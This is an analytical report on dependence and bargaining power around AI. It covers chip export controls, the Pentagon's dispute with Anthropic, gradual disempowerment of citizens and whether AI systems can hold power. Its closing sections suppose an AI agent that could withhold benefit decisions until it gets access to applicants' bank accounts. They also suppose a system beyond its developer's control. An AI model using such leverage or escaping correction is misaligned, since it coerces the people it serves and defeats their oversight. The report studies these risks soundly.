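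Alternatives get scarcer further down this chain. A firm may be able to change models in a day, but moving to another cloud can take months and building a chip factory takes years. Companies further down the chain also have less power over individual users. A developer can close one customer's account in a moment, while TSMC has no practical way to single out a city benefits office. A firm that keeps accounts with three developers has protected itself against losing one account but hardly at all against a chip shortage, since all three developers may need the same chips.

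### States and chokepoints

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states can exploit this kind of concentration. Networks of trade and finance tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever most others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can make it hand over information about its users, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The state can also make the hub shut someone out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

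SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments, provides examples of both. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure. A state can use a hub in these ways only if it has laws and agencies that can direct the hub, and many states that host important companies lack them.

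The United States has used the chokepoint effect in AI most openly with chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, and its rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In April 2025 it extended the requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia warned that this could cost it $5.5 billion. In August the government agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

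The government therefore got a concession from Nvidia, which needed the licence, but found it harder to get one from China, which preferred to develop its own suppliers. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on its own exports of rare earths, which makers of chips and chipmaking equipment need. After talks between the two presidents, China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended some of its export rules. Each country had something the other could not quickly replace, so neither could cut off supply without expecting harm in return.

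### Cutting off a customer without demanding anything

In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew most direct access to its Claude models from Windsurf, a company that makes a tool for programmers. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic did not want to supply a rival. Windsurf stayed in business by turning to other companies that hosted Claude and promoting Google's Gemini as a substitute, but many of its users had chosen it for Claude. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored the access.

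That September, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority owners in China or other countries it does not supply, wherever the companies operated. These companies had alternatives. Chinese developers offered capable models at low prices, and one developer, Zhipu, quickly advertised help with switching. Anthropic lost some revenue, but the excluded companies had nothing to offer that would have changed its decision.

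Later the same month, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. *The Guardian* had reported in August that the unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. According to the newspaper, the unit moved the data out within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon instead. Microsoft acted under pressure from its employees and others, but enforcing its rule probably did little to stop the surveillance.

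All three suppliers' decisions did some harm to a customer, but only Microsoft had a condition that the customer could have met by behaving differently. A supplier that simply leaves gets no concessions from that customer, though it may get some from others. After June 2025, a company that sold access to Claude had a reason to hesitate before accepting an offer from one of Anthropic's competitors. If any company turned down such an offer for that reason, Anthropic would have influenced it without threatening it directly.

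### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented dispute over access to AI involves a much stronger customer, the U.S. government. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. By February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). It ran there through a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir.

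Claude had several close commercial competitors, and three of them (ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok) were already on the military's unclassified systems. But a model needs security approval to run on classified systems. Anthropic was the first developer to get it, in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The Pentagon had therefore partly created its own shortage of alternatives. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because the other developers were "just behind" in specialized government uses.

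In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its limits on how the military could use Claude and to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The court remarked that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential in the second.

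The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, and Anthropic had plenty of other customers. The threat was frightening because it extended to those customers. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least twenty times the contract's annual value. Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses generously because it was suing over them, but even a much lower figure would exceed the contract's value. The threat resembles Emerson's fourth balancing operation, except that a government can try to remove the other side's alternatives by order, without forming a coalition.

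Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. Both allowed the military up to six months to switch, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime.

How quickly each agency stopped using Claude is a rough guide to how much it depended on it. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it within about a week. The department that had called the supplier a danger needed months. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it apparently didn't know how much it relied on Claude until it had to stop using it.

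### What Anthropic could and could not withhold

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. That ability would have given Anthropic direct leverage, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company had no means of doing either. Once a model is running on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what people type into it. The two limits existed only in the contract, and the software did not enforce them.

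Anthropic did control the terms of sale and the supply of later models. Access to later models matters because a deployed model stays the same while competitors' models improve, so a military that kept an old copy of Claude would gradually fall behind. Anthropic never threatened to withdraw the model it had already supplied, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company.

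Hegseth nevertheless accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military decisions. The accusation has some merit, although the court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for a role in operations beyond its usage policy. If an organization has only one supplier, the supplier's conditions limit what the organization can do until it finds another, whatever the supplier intends. The Pentagon could shorten that period by approving more models.

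Estimates of how long it would take to replace Claude depended on which tasks people counted. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple. Rebuilding the tools around it, getting security approval and retraining staff would take longer. Staff knew Claude's typical mistakes and would now face different ones. In March, officials quoted in heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* expected to need more than a month. On 1 May, the department signed agreements with seven companies for its classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

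The deadline for removing Claude passed around the start of September. About a week later, the official in charge said that about 90% of the classified work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of one's view of Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. In October, Palantir's technology chief said that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

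Both men had reasons to call the change a success. One anonymous official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, which any developer's model would have lacked there. Even allowing for exaggeration, the department seems to have replaced its only classified model in under eight months, during a war. In Keohane and Nye's terms, the department was sensitive to losing Claude but not very vulnerable.

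### Who gave way

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon gave way on the two limits. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the demand for unrestricted use, then added limits on surveillance after protests from the public and its own staff, so the Pentagon did not get everything it wanted from OpenAI either. Anthropic's refusal may have made it easier for OpenAI's critics to ask for the same terms.

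The threat may have worked better on companies it wasn't aimed at. One official acknowledged to Axios in February that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other three developers. If a developer then dropped a condition before raising it, there would be no record of it. It is hard to tell how often this happened, since the three had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for unclassified military use.

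The courts limited how much of the threat the government could carry out. In March the California court blocked the measures while it heard the case, and in August it ruled them unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The court left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington under a different law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court there voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, finding "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk.

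In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that in April contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. The government had stopped being a customer itself but had not made Anthropic's other customers leave.

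The government also still wanted some of Anthropic's products. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk, the official negotiating with the company wrote that "we are very close here". In April the press reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using a newer Anthropic model called Mythos. In September the government's purchasing agency was still offering Claude at $1 per user, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*.

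### What the suppliers need

Pfeffer and Salancik listed conditions under which an organization will probably do what an outsider demands. The outsider controls something critical to the organization, the organization controls nothing critical to the outsider, and the demand does not conflict with those of other parties the organization needs. For Anthropic, the first condition held at most partly, and the second did not hold because the military needed Claude. The third probably did not hold either. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", and some of the engineers it depends on presumably joined for that purpose.

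AI developers also depend on revenue more than most software companies do, because they commit to paying for chips and data centres years ahead. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI. OpenAI could hardly operate without data centres on that scale, and Microsoft would struggle to find another customer of that size, so each has a great deal of power over the other.

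Electricity companies have little discretion over existing customers but more over new ones. A developer may wait years to connect a new data centre to the grid, and local officials can refuse permission to build it. Owners of data also have some leverage, although they may have to go to court to use it. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

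None of this helps the benefits office much. A developer depends heavily on its customers as a group, but very little on any one of them unless that customer is huge. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's other sales, and Microsoft can negotiate over hundreds of billions of dollars, but a city that buys one licence can withhold only its own fee. The city may even be worse off when its supplier depends on somebody powerful, because the supplier may have to pass on conditions it would never have chosen.

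### Does competition keep this leverage small?

Several developers sell models of similar quality, so one that raised its price sharply or imposed an unpopular condition would lose customers to the others. Most programs send a model ordinary written instructions, which a competitor's model can usually follow with some adjustment. Customers also watch how suppliers behave, and a supplier that exploited a customer who couldn't easily switch would frighten its other customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about relying on it after the government's measures against the company. On this view, the Pentagon's trouble came from an approval process that had shut out competing models, and the trouble eased once they were allowed in.

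This argument is strong for people who use a general-purpose chatbot and can open another one in a minute, but weaker for organizations that have built their work around one system. Of the benefits office's $5.0 million dependence, $4.7 million is the cost of moving to the rival product, and better rival models don't reduce that cost.

Competition can still help the office before it signs. A supplier that expects to collect an extra $4.7 million from a trapped customer can afford to offer up to that much in early discounts, and competitors will push it to do so. The office might then pay a fair price over the whole contract. (The government's $1 licences for Claude could be such a discount, or simply advertising.) But a discount can compensate only for demands the buyer foresees. The office might guess that the fee will rise, and negotiate accordingly, without imagining that its supplier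 will one day ask for the applicants' records.

Competition also fails when every supplier has to impose the same condition. Export rules cover all American makers of advanced chips, so a Chinese company can't avoid them by switching from one to another. A national government could likewise order every seller of benefits software to reject a certain group of applicants. The city could then choose among five excellent products at falling prices, but all five would reject those applicants.

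In several of these disputes, suppliers refused service or governments attached conditions to trade. None began with an AI developer raising prices for customers who could not leave. Such increases may be rare because competition prevents them, or because developers still want new customers more than higher fees from existing ones. The second explanation would hold only while the market is growing quickly, and customers who choose a system now will probably still be using it when that growth ends.

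## What happens when institutions need people less

Companies and governments that control AI also depend on people to work for them, buy from them, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. By Emerson's equations, people have power over these institutions to the extent that the institutions need them. The forty caseworkers at the benefits office had this power. If they had all walked out, the city could not have decided any applications, so it had a reason to listen to their complaints. Once the AI system was deciding every case, the city could have let a walkout last for months.

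### Influence that comes from being needed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and governments serve human interests as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. These institutions also need human work and thought to function, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody is making demands. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers tends to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse orders, and so can't treat those officers' communities too badly.

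If AI takes over this work, institutions will need people less, even if no AI system seeks power. A firm replaces staff because its competitors have done so, and a government automates its army because a rival might. Firms may also stop training people for tasks they expect to automate, so people can become less useful before the technology is ready.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In the more extreme one, automated companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy.

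This argument is about what could happen if AI can do nearly everything people do, and it is hard to test. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has seen a society whose institutions could do without people, so it is difficult to know how much of institutions' good behaviour comes from needing people.

### A state that needs its citizens less

Suppose the citizens and the state of an invented country each work out what they would lose in a year if the other stopped cooperating, even after finding the best substitute. Citizens would lose courts, policing and other services worth $90 billion. The state would lose $60 billion in taxes on people's work and spending, and $20 billion worth of work by officials, soldiers and police. AI then takes over much of the economy and the administration. Taxes on AI companies' profits replace $40 billion of the state's old revenue, and machines do three quarters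 of the official work. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' dependence on the state | 90 | 90 |
| State's dependence on citizens' taxes | 60 | 20 |
| State's dependence on citizens' official work | 20 | 5 |
| State's total dependence on citizens | 80 | 25 |
| State's power advantage | 10 | 65 |

The state's power advantage (citizens' dependence on the state minus its dependence on them) grows by $55 billion, entirely because the state needs citizens less. The state has no more power over citizens than before, and it may still provide the same services. But the limit on the concessions citizens can press it for falls from $80 billion to $25 billion. They might not notice until the government cuts a service and a protest that would once have worked fails.

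The example treats citizens as if they could all withdraw their cooperation together, which they hardly ever do. It also leaves out elections.

### The comparison with oil

Some governments get their income largely from sources that require little work from most of their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of online essays by Drago and Laine, argues that AI could put many more governments in this position. Drago and Laine think powerful organizations look after ordinary people because people bring in money or can affect who stays in power. A government that taxes wages earns more when its citizens are better educated, but one that sells oil doesn't. AI resembles oil in that it takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and states are likely to control it, and the income from it doesn't have to depend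 on most people's work.

Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI because, unlike oil, it does not run out and could replace the workers, officials and soldiers an oil state still needs. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil brings in about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They also argue that a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even though parents will probably always want human teachers.

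Research on oil states supports part of this comparison. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reports that most studies find oil makes autocracies last longer, and that a statistical summary of 29 studies found it harms democracy overall. Some studies of existing democracies find that oil makes them more stable, others that it has no effect, and others that it helps to bring down poorer ones. The research is therefore a clearer warning about autocracies, where AI income might help rulers put off reform, than about established democracies such as the United States, where many of the leading AI developers are based.

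It is also unclear why oil has this effect. The usual explanation is that rulers with oil money can lower taxes and buy support, and that people who pay little tax demand less of their government. In a field experiment in Indonesia that Ross describes, a treatment involving taxation led people to monitor officials more closely, while one involving a windfall did not. This suggests that citizens may lose influence both because the state stops needing them and because they stop watching officials closely. But the cross-country evidence for the tax explanation is fragile.

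In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found no sign that resource wealth held back democracy. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that this was true only until the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often. By then, many oil-exporting governments had nationalized the industry or forced better terms on the foreign companies that used to keep most of the profits.

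If Andersen and Ross are right, a large AI industry would not by itself make a government independent of its citizens. The government would also have to capture the industry's profits, which now go mostly to private companies. This is uncertain, since Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, judge that researchers are perhaps further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier.

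Guyana is a recent test case. ExxonMobil discovered huge oil deposits off its coast in 2015, and oil now provides over 37% of government revenue. After losing a confidence vote in 2018, the government delayed elections for over a year, and after losing the election of March 2020, it refused to hand over power for five months. Swenson and Schmoll (2026) conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil was not the cause. They blame winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country and parties with little commitment to democracy, both of which predate the oil. One country can't refute a general tendency, but a government may resist losing power for reasons unrelated to its income.

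Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2024) argue that rulers of oil states spend on welfare when they face threats of subversion, as Oman's did in the 1960s and 1970s. People who can endanger a state can therefore get concessions from it even if it doesn't need their work. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would last in an autocracy with advanced AI, because surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt hopeless.

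### Jobs, pay and bargaining power

Employers in general show little sign so far of needing fewer people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026. Employment in these firms had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

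The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Firms hired fewer young people for these jobs but did not dismiss more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

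AI may not be the cause. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjusting for occupations' exposure to interest rates made almost no difference. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halved the gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 to 9 percentage points. For 2022 to 2024, national survey data show a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll records, and the true figure could be zero. Several other studies have found no widespread job losses in exposed occupations, and almost all businesses in the Census Bureau survey reported no change in headcount. But according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, other studies have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers in exposed occupations in the United States and Britain.

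All of this measures employment, not bargaining power. A firm might keep all its staff but need each of them less, because an AI system could cover for them during a strike. Another might lay off most of its staff and then depend heavily on the few who remain, if they are as hard to replace as the mechanics in the tobacco factories.

Pay is a more direct measure, since people who are easy to replace usually find it harder to get a raise. In the payroll data, base pay has changed little with exposure to AI. Among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, which could reflect a small loss of bargaining power. There was no clear pattern for young new hires. These figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, and employers are often slow to change salaries. Even if pay rises, the gains might not last. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues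 present, wages grow while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do them all.

The share of national income that goes to workers would show whether their economic position as a group is weakening. Kulveit and colleagues report that this share has stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. It held steady through many waves of automation, which is some reason to expect it to do so again, but those machines did not compete with people at nearly every mental task.

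Measuring how long similar employers with and without AI can keep operating during a strike would be more informative than counting strikes. Strikes may be rare either because employers give in early or because workers know they would lose.

### Votes

People can vote even when their work isn't needed. Politicians who want office depend on those votes, which an AI system can't supply, so the invented state's $65 billion advantage overstates how weak its citizens would be if it held free elections. Norway shows how much democracy can matter. It was already a stable democracy with a capable, honest bureaucracy when it discovered oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, although most Norwegians were never needed to produce the oil. Drago and Laine themselves think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse.

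Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to recommend laws and write them, until neither politicians nor voters could follow what the state was doing. A government that no longer needed people's taxes or work would also risk less by restricting their rights.

Votes give people power only if the losers leave office, and so far other people have had to make sure that they do. In Guyana, the president conceded only after a recount and months of pressure from home and abroad. If an army of machines obeyed whoever was in office, a president in that position might hold out much longer. This argument is most convincing for countries where governments already resist leaving office after losing elections. Parties that have handed over power peacefully for generations presumably do so for more reasons than fear of the army.

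### Consumers and owners

A company that replaces its workers still needs customers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. But most people depend mainly on wages for the money they spend. One firm's layoffs barely affect its own sales, so each firm has little reason to keep its workers, even if all firms would lose customers once they had all cut jobs. Drago and Laine add that companies could increasingly trade with one another, with governments and with the very rich.

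The comparison with oil is weaker here. An oil state can sell abroad and ignore its own people's incomes, whereas many of the businesses that buy AI sell to households, directly or indirectly. Companies may therefore need people as consumers for longer than they need them as workers.

People who own shares in AI companies could live well without a wage. Kulveit and colleagues accept this but doubt that ownership would preserve people's influence. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats still stayed comfortable and kept their legal rights, and most people would probably settle for that. But ownership would not help people who start with little.

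A government could instead tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on the state for their living. Suppose the invented state paid its citizens $40 billion a year to replace wages they could no longer earn. Their dependence on the state would rise from $90 billion to $130 billion, and the state's power advantage from $65 billion to $105 billion. The payments would leave citizens better off but more exposed to the government's demands. How exposed they were would depend on whether the government could stop the payments. If the law guaranteed the payments and courts enforced it, citizens would be more like customers of an electricity company that has to serve everyone.

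### Rights without economic usefulness

Democracies already protect many people whose work nobody needs. Retired people cost governments a great deal in pensions and health care, but they vote, so politicians rarely ignore them. In 1918 Britain stopped denying the vote to people who received poor relief, a group with almost no economic power. Being needed has also not guaranteed rights. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on the work of enslaved people but gave them almost no rights.

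These cases show that people can have rights without being useful, but not that rights would survive if hardly anyone were useful. No country has yet had a majority that its economy and government didn't need. Pensioners live among workers who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Britain extended the vote in 1918, at the end of a war in which the state had needed millions of soldiers and factory workers, which is what Kulveit and colleagues would predict.

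The applicants at the benefits office have never supplied anything the office needs. Their claim to help with rent is a legal one, so it remained valid after the caseworkers left. But a caseworker who thought a rejection was wrong could refuse to sign it, warn a manager or tell the applicant how to appeal. Since the office replaced the caseworkers, applicants have had to find mistakes themselves.

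## Whether an AI system can itself hold this power

Moving to a rival product would cost the benefits office $5.0 million, so the office depends on its current one. In Emerson's equations, that dependence equals another party's power over the office. So far, this report has treated that power as the company's, because the company can withhold the system. But the system does the work, and some writers on AI believe a system in this position can hold power itself.

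Emerson's text makes it hard to settle whether an AI system can hold this power. Emerson defined an actor as a person or a group, and a computer program is neither. He also thought that power can be observed only when A makes a demand that B resists, so measuring it requires looking for changes in B's conduct that A's demands caused. The idea of unused power makes sense for the company, which could write another letter tomorrow, but less so for a program that would never make a demand.

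In Emerson's theory, each party can grant or deny what the other wants, so he can't have meant his equations to cover everything that people need. A farmer depends on rain and rain doesn't depend on the farmer, so the equations would give rain an enormous power advantage, even though rain can't be withheld until the farmer agrees to something. An AI system might be able to withhold what people need from it, as the company can, or it might be like rain.

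### Intentions and threats

In his 1938 book *Power* (published in a Japanese and English edition as *権力*), Bertrand Russell defined power as the production of intended effects. On his definition, a system without intentions has no power, however much it changes people's lives. According to *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025), several later writers, including the sociologist Dennis Wrong, also tie power to intended effects.

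Under Bachrach and Baratz's stricter conditions, A has power over B only if they want different things, B complies, and B does so for fear of losing something he values more than what he would gain by refusing. They imagine an armed sentry who orders strangers to halt. One stranger is a soldier who would obey any sentry, armed or not, so the sentry has no power over him. Another is a saboteur who runs for the gate and is shot dead. The sentry has used force on him rather than power, because he never complied. A third man wants to die and ignores the order so that the sentry will shoot him. Bachrach and Baratz think this man has power over the sentry, who would face prison and dishonour for failing to shoot.

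In that last case the sentry has the gun, but somebody else uses it to get what he wants. The same can happen with an AI system. An applicant who hands over bank statements because she fears rejection meets all three conditions, but the system only applies a rule that the city set, and it is the city that benefits from her compliance.

Bachrach and Baratz also hold that power requires clear communication. A sentry who shouts at a deaf man has no power over him at that moment. This requirement excludes much of the influence that AI systems have through anticipated reactions, because people often have to guess what a system wants of them, if it wants anything.

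### Power as a capacity

In *Power*, Lukes (2005) defines power as an agent's ability to bring about significant effects by furthering its own interests or affecting other people's. He argues that this requires neither an intention nor an action. Looking only at who wins disputes is a mistake because an ability can go unused. Counting resources is also a mistake, since the United States had far more weapons than its opponents in Vietnam and still could not get its way. By the same reasoning, a system that makes 96,000 decisions a year can do a lot of work, but this alone doesn't show that it has power.

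Lukes still reserves power for agents, whether individuals or groups. He says people can typically choose whether to use their powers. Unintended effects can count, but only if the agent could have foreseen them. So even if power does not require intention, a machine does not have power merely because it affects people.

Abizadeh argues that an agent can have power without acting or intending anything, as long as outcomes follow the agent's preferences. A mafia godfather may never have to give an order, because his henchmen guess what he wants and do it. Abizadeh's test is whether an outcome would come about if the agent were to favour it. Causing the outcome isn't enough. In an example that goes back to the philosopher Peter Morriss, a man takes out his wallet to give to a beggar, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery but did not exercise power over the thief,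 because he did not want to be robbed. An undercover police officer who took out a wallet in order to be robbed would be exercising power.

Someone can hold power without enjoying or wanting it. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, but he could not give it up without a change in the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most neorepublicans, political philosophers who object to living at another's mercy, think that only beings able to act on beliefs and desires can dominate anyone. They also think that a man who rejects patriarchy may still have unjust power over women. Likewise, a developer that disliked its power over a benefits office would still have it.

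Whether an AI system can hold power as a capacity therefore depends on whether it can favour one outcome over another. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats this as largely an empirical matter. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion that if explaining a system's behaviour by beliefs and desires is useful, that is good evidence that the system really has them. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) disagrees, arguing that people set an AI system's purposes from outside and that even the randomness in a chatbot's answers is a design decision.

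Where an AI system's goals came from is a weak reason to deny that they give it power. Employees get most of their goals at work from an employer, and a company gets its purpose from its founders, but both can have power over other people. Some current models also act on goals their operators did not set.

### Power without a holder

Some theorists attribute power to social structures, the networks of roles, rules and expectations that steer people towards certain outcomes. Emerson came close to this when he suggested that two people who depend heavily on each other might be controlled "by the relation itself". *Computational authority in platform society* (Airoldi, 2023) extends the idea to machine learning. It begins from the sociologist Bruno Latour's argument that nobody can understand domination by looking only at relations among people, because objects help hold those relations in place.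 It then describes four kinds of power, including opaque coercion and structural conditioning.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) goes further and calls some AI systems societal actors. It argues that they wield power, and that anything that wields independent power over society is by definition an actor. Regulators and rival firms can observe these systems and respond to them, but can't fully predict or control them because their workings are opaque. People can also observe and respond to the weather without being able to fully predict or control it, so the argument needs some further reason to think that the systems wield power rather than just have large effects.

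Lazar grants that "power" may fit structures, but prefers to keep it for agents. He argues that other concepts can describe how a structure distributes benefits and harms, but no other concept describes one agent's hold over another. This is mostly a choice of vocabulary, and a sensible one here, because leverage is the ability to obtain concessions, which a structure cannot use.

Structures still greatly affect who has power. Vrousalis describes structural domination as a relation among dominators, the people they dominate, and the roles and norms that uphold the arrangement. On this account, dominators under capitalism have collective power without acting together or sharing any intention. AI suppliers could have such power over cities that had all dismissed their caseworkers, even if the suppliers never spoke to one another.

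### Dependence between agents with goals

The Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi developed an account of dependence that covers people and machines alike. In the version in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), an agent has goals, beliefs, plans, resources and things it can do. Agent A depends on agent B for a task if A lacks the power to do it and B has that power. Having the power means being likely enough to succeed:

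B's probability of completing the task > σ

Here σ is a high threshold, such as 0.9. Someone who could do the task alone, but less conveniently, can also depend on B.

On this account, if the benefits system has goals of its own, it is an agent, and the office can depend on it directly. If it has none, it is a resource the company owns, and the office depends on the company.

The account also separates real dependence from believed dependence. Bargaining strength comes from what the parties believe, so if the office wrongly thinks that no rival product would work, the company can demand better terms than the facts justify. An agent also can't use a power it doesn't know it has, so an AI agent that had no idea how hard it was to replace couldn't exploit that fact.

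Maas's *Freedom in the Digital Age* is about the power developers have over the people their systems affect. Castelfranchi's account shows how developers can exercise that power through software. A person who needs a bank loan cannot approve it herself. The bank can, and it uses a program to score her application. She depends on the developers, who chose what the program measures, and on the bank, which chose to act on its scores, even though she seems to depend on the program itself. Maas traces developers' dominance to who gets to make decisions, technical limitations of AI systems, and social structures that favour developers, none of which requires the program to have any power of its own.

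### Effective control

Lazar allows that an AI system might itself hold power if, roughly, it can substantially affect someone, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A program that applies rules its designers wrote is only a tool, but a system that learned its own rules and works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to control may hold power. Lazar stresses that this requires much less than consciousness or moral agency, so we don't first have to settle whether an AI wants recognition, which matters for Hegel's master.

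Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of systems that exercise power over their users. This is hard to reconcile with the third condition, because their developers can retrain or withdraw them. His claim may hold for what a chatbot says in individual conversations, since no employee decides its answers, but not for whether it remains available. Leverage depends mainly on control over availability, because it comes from being able to withhold something.

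*AI Narrative Breakdown* treats AI systems as tools partly because manufacturers correct them. But employers also correct employees, and sometimes dismiss them. Correction shows that the employer has power over the employee, but it is weak evidence about whether the employee has power over customers.

Emerson's idea of availability offers a way to measure control. Suppose the benefits system began to hold back decisions, and the company could restore an earlier version within two weeks, at a cost to the office of $0.1 million in delays. The office's dependence on the company would be $5.0 million, but its dependence on the misbehaving version would be only $0.1 million. If the company could no longer restore or replace the system, the office could escape it only by moving to the rival product. The system's power over the office would rise to $5.0 million, and the company would lose its own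 power over the office because it could no longer promise to make the system work. A developer that loses control of a system others need therefore also loses the power that the system gave it over them.

### Three invented cases

In these variations on the benefits office, the office needs the system equally badly.

In the first, the company makes the system display a message telling staff that decisions will stop on Friday unless the office accepts a higher fee, and the office pays.

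In the second, the system is an AI agent whose goal is to clear applications quickly. It could work faster with access to applicants' bank accounts, but the office has refused to grant it. The agent could withhold decisions until the office agreed, but it has not done so.

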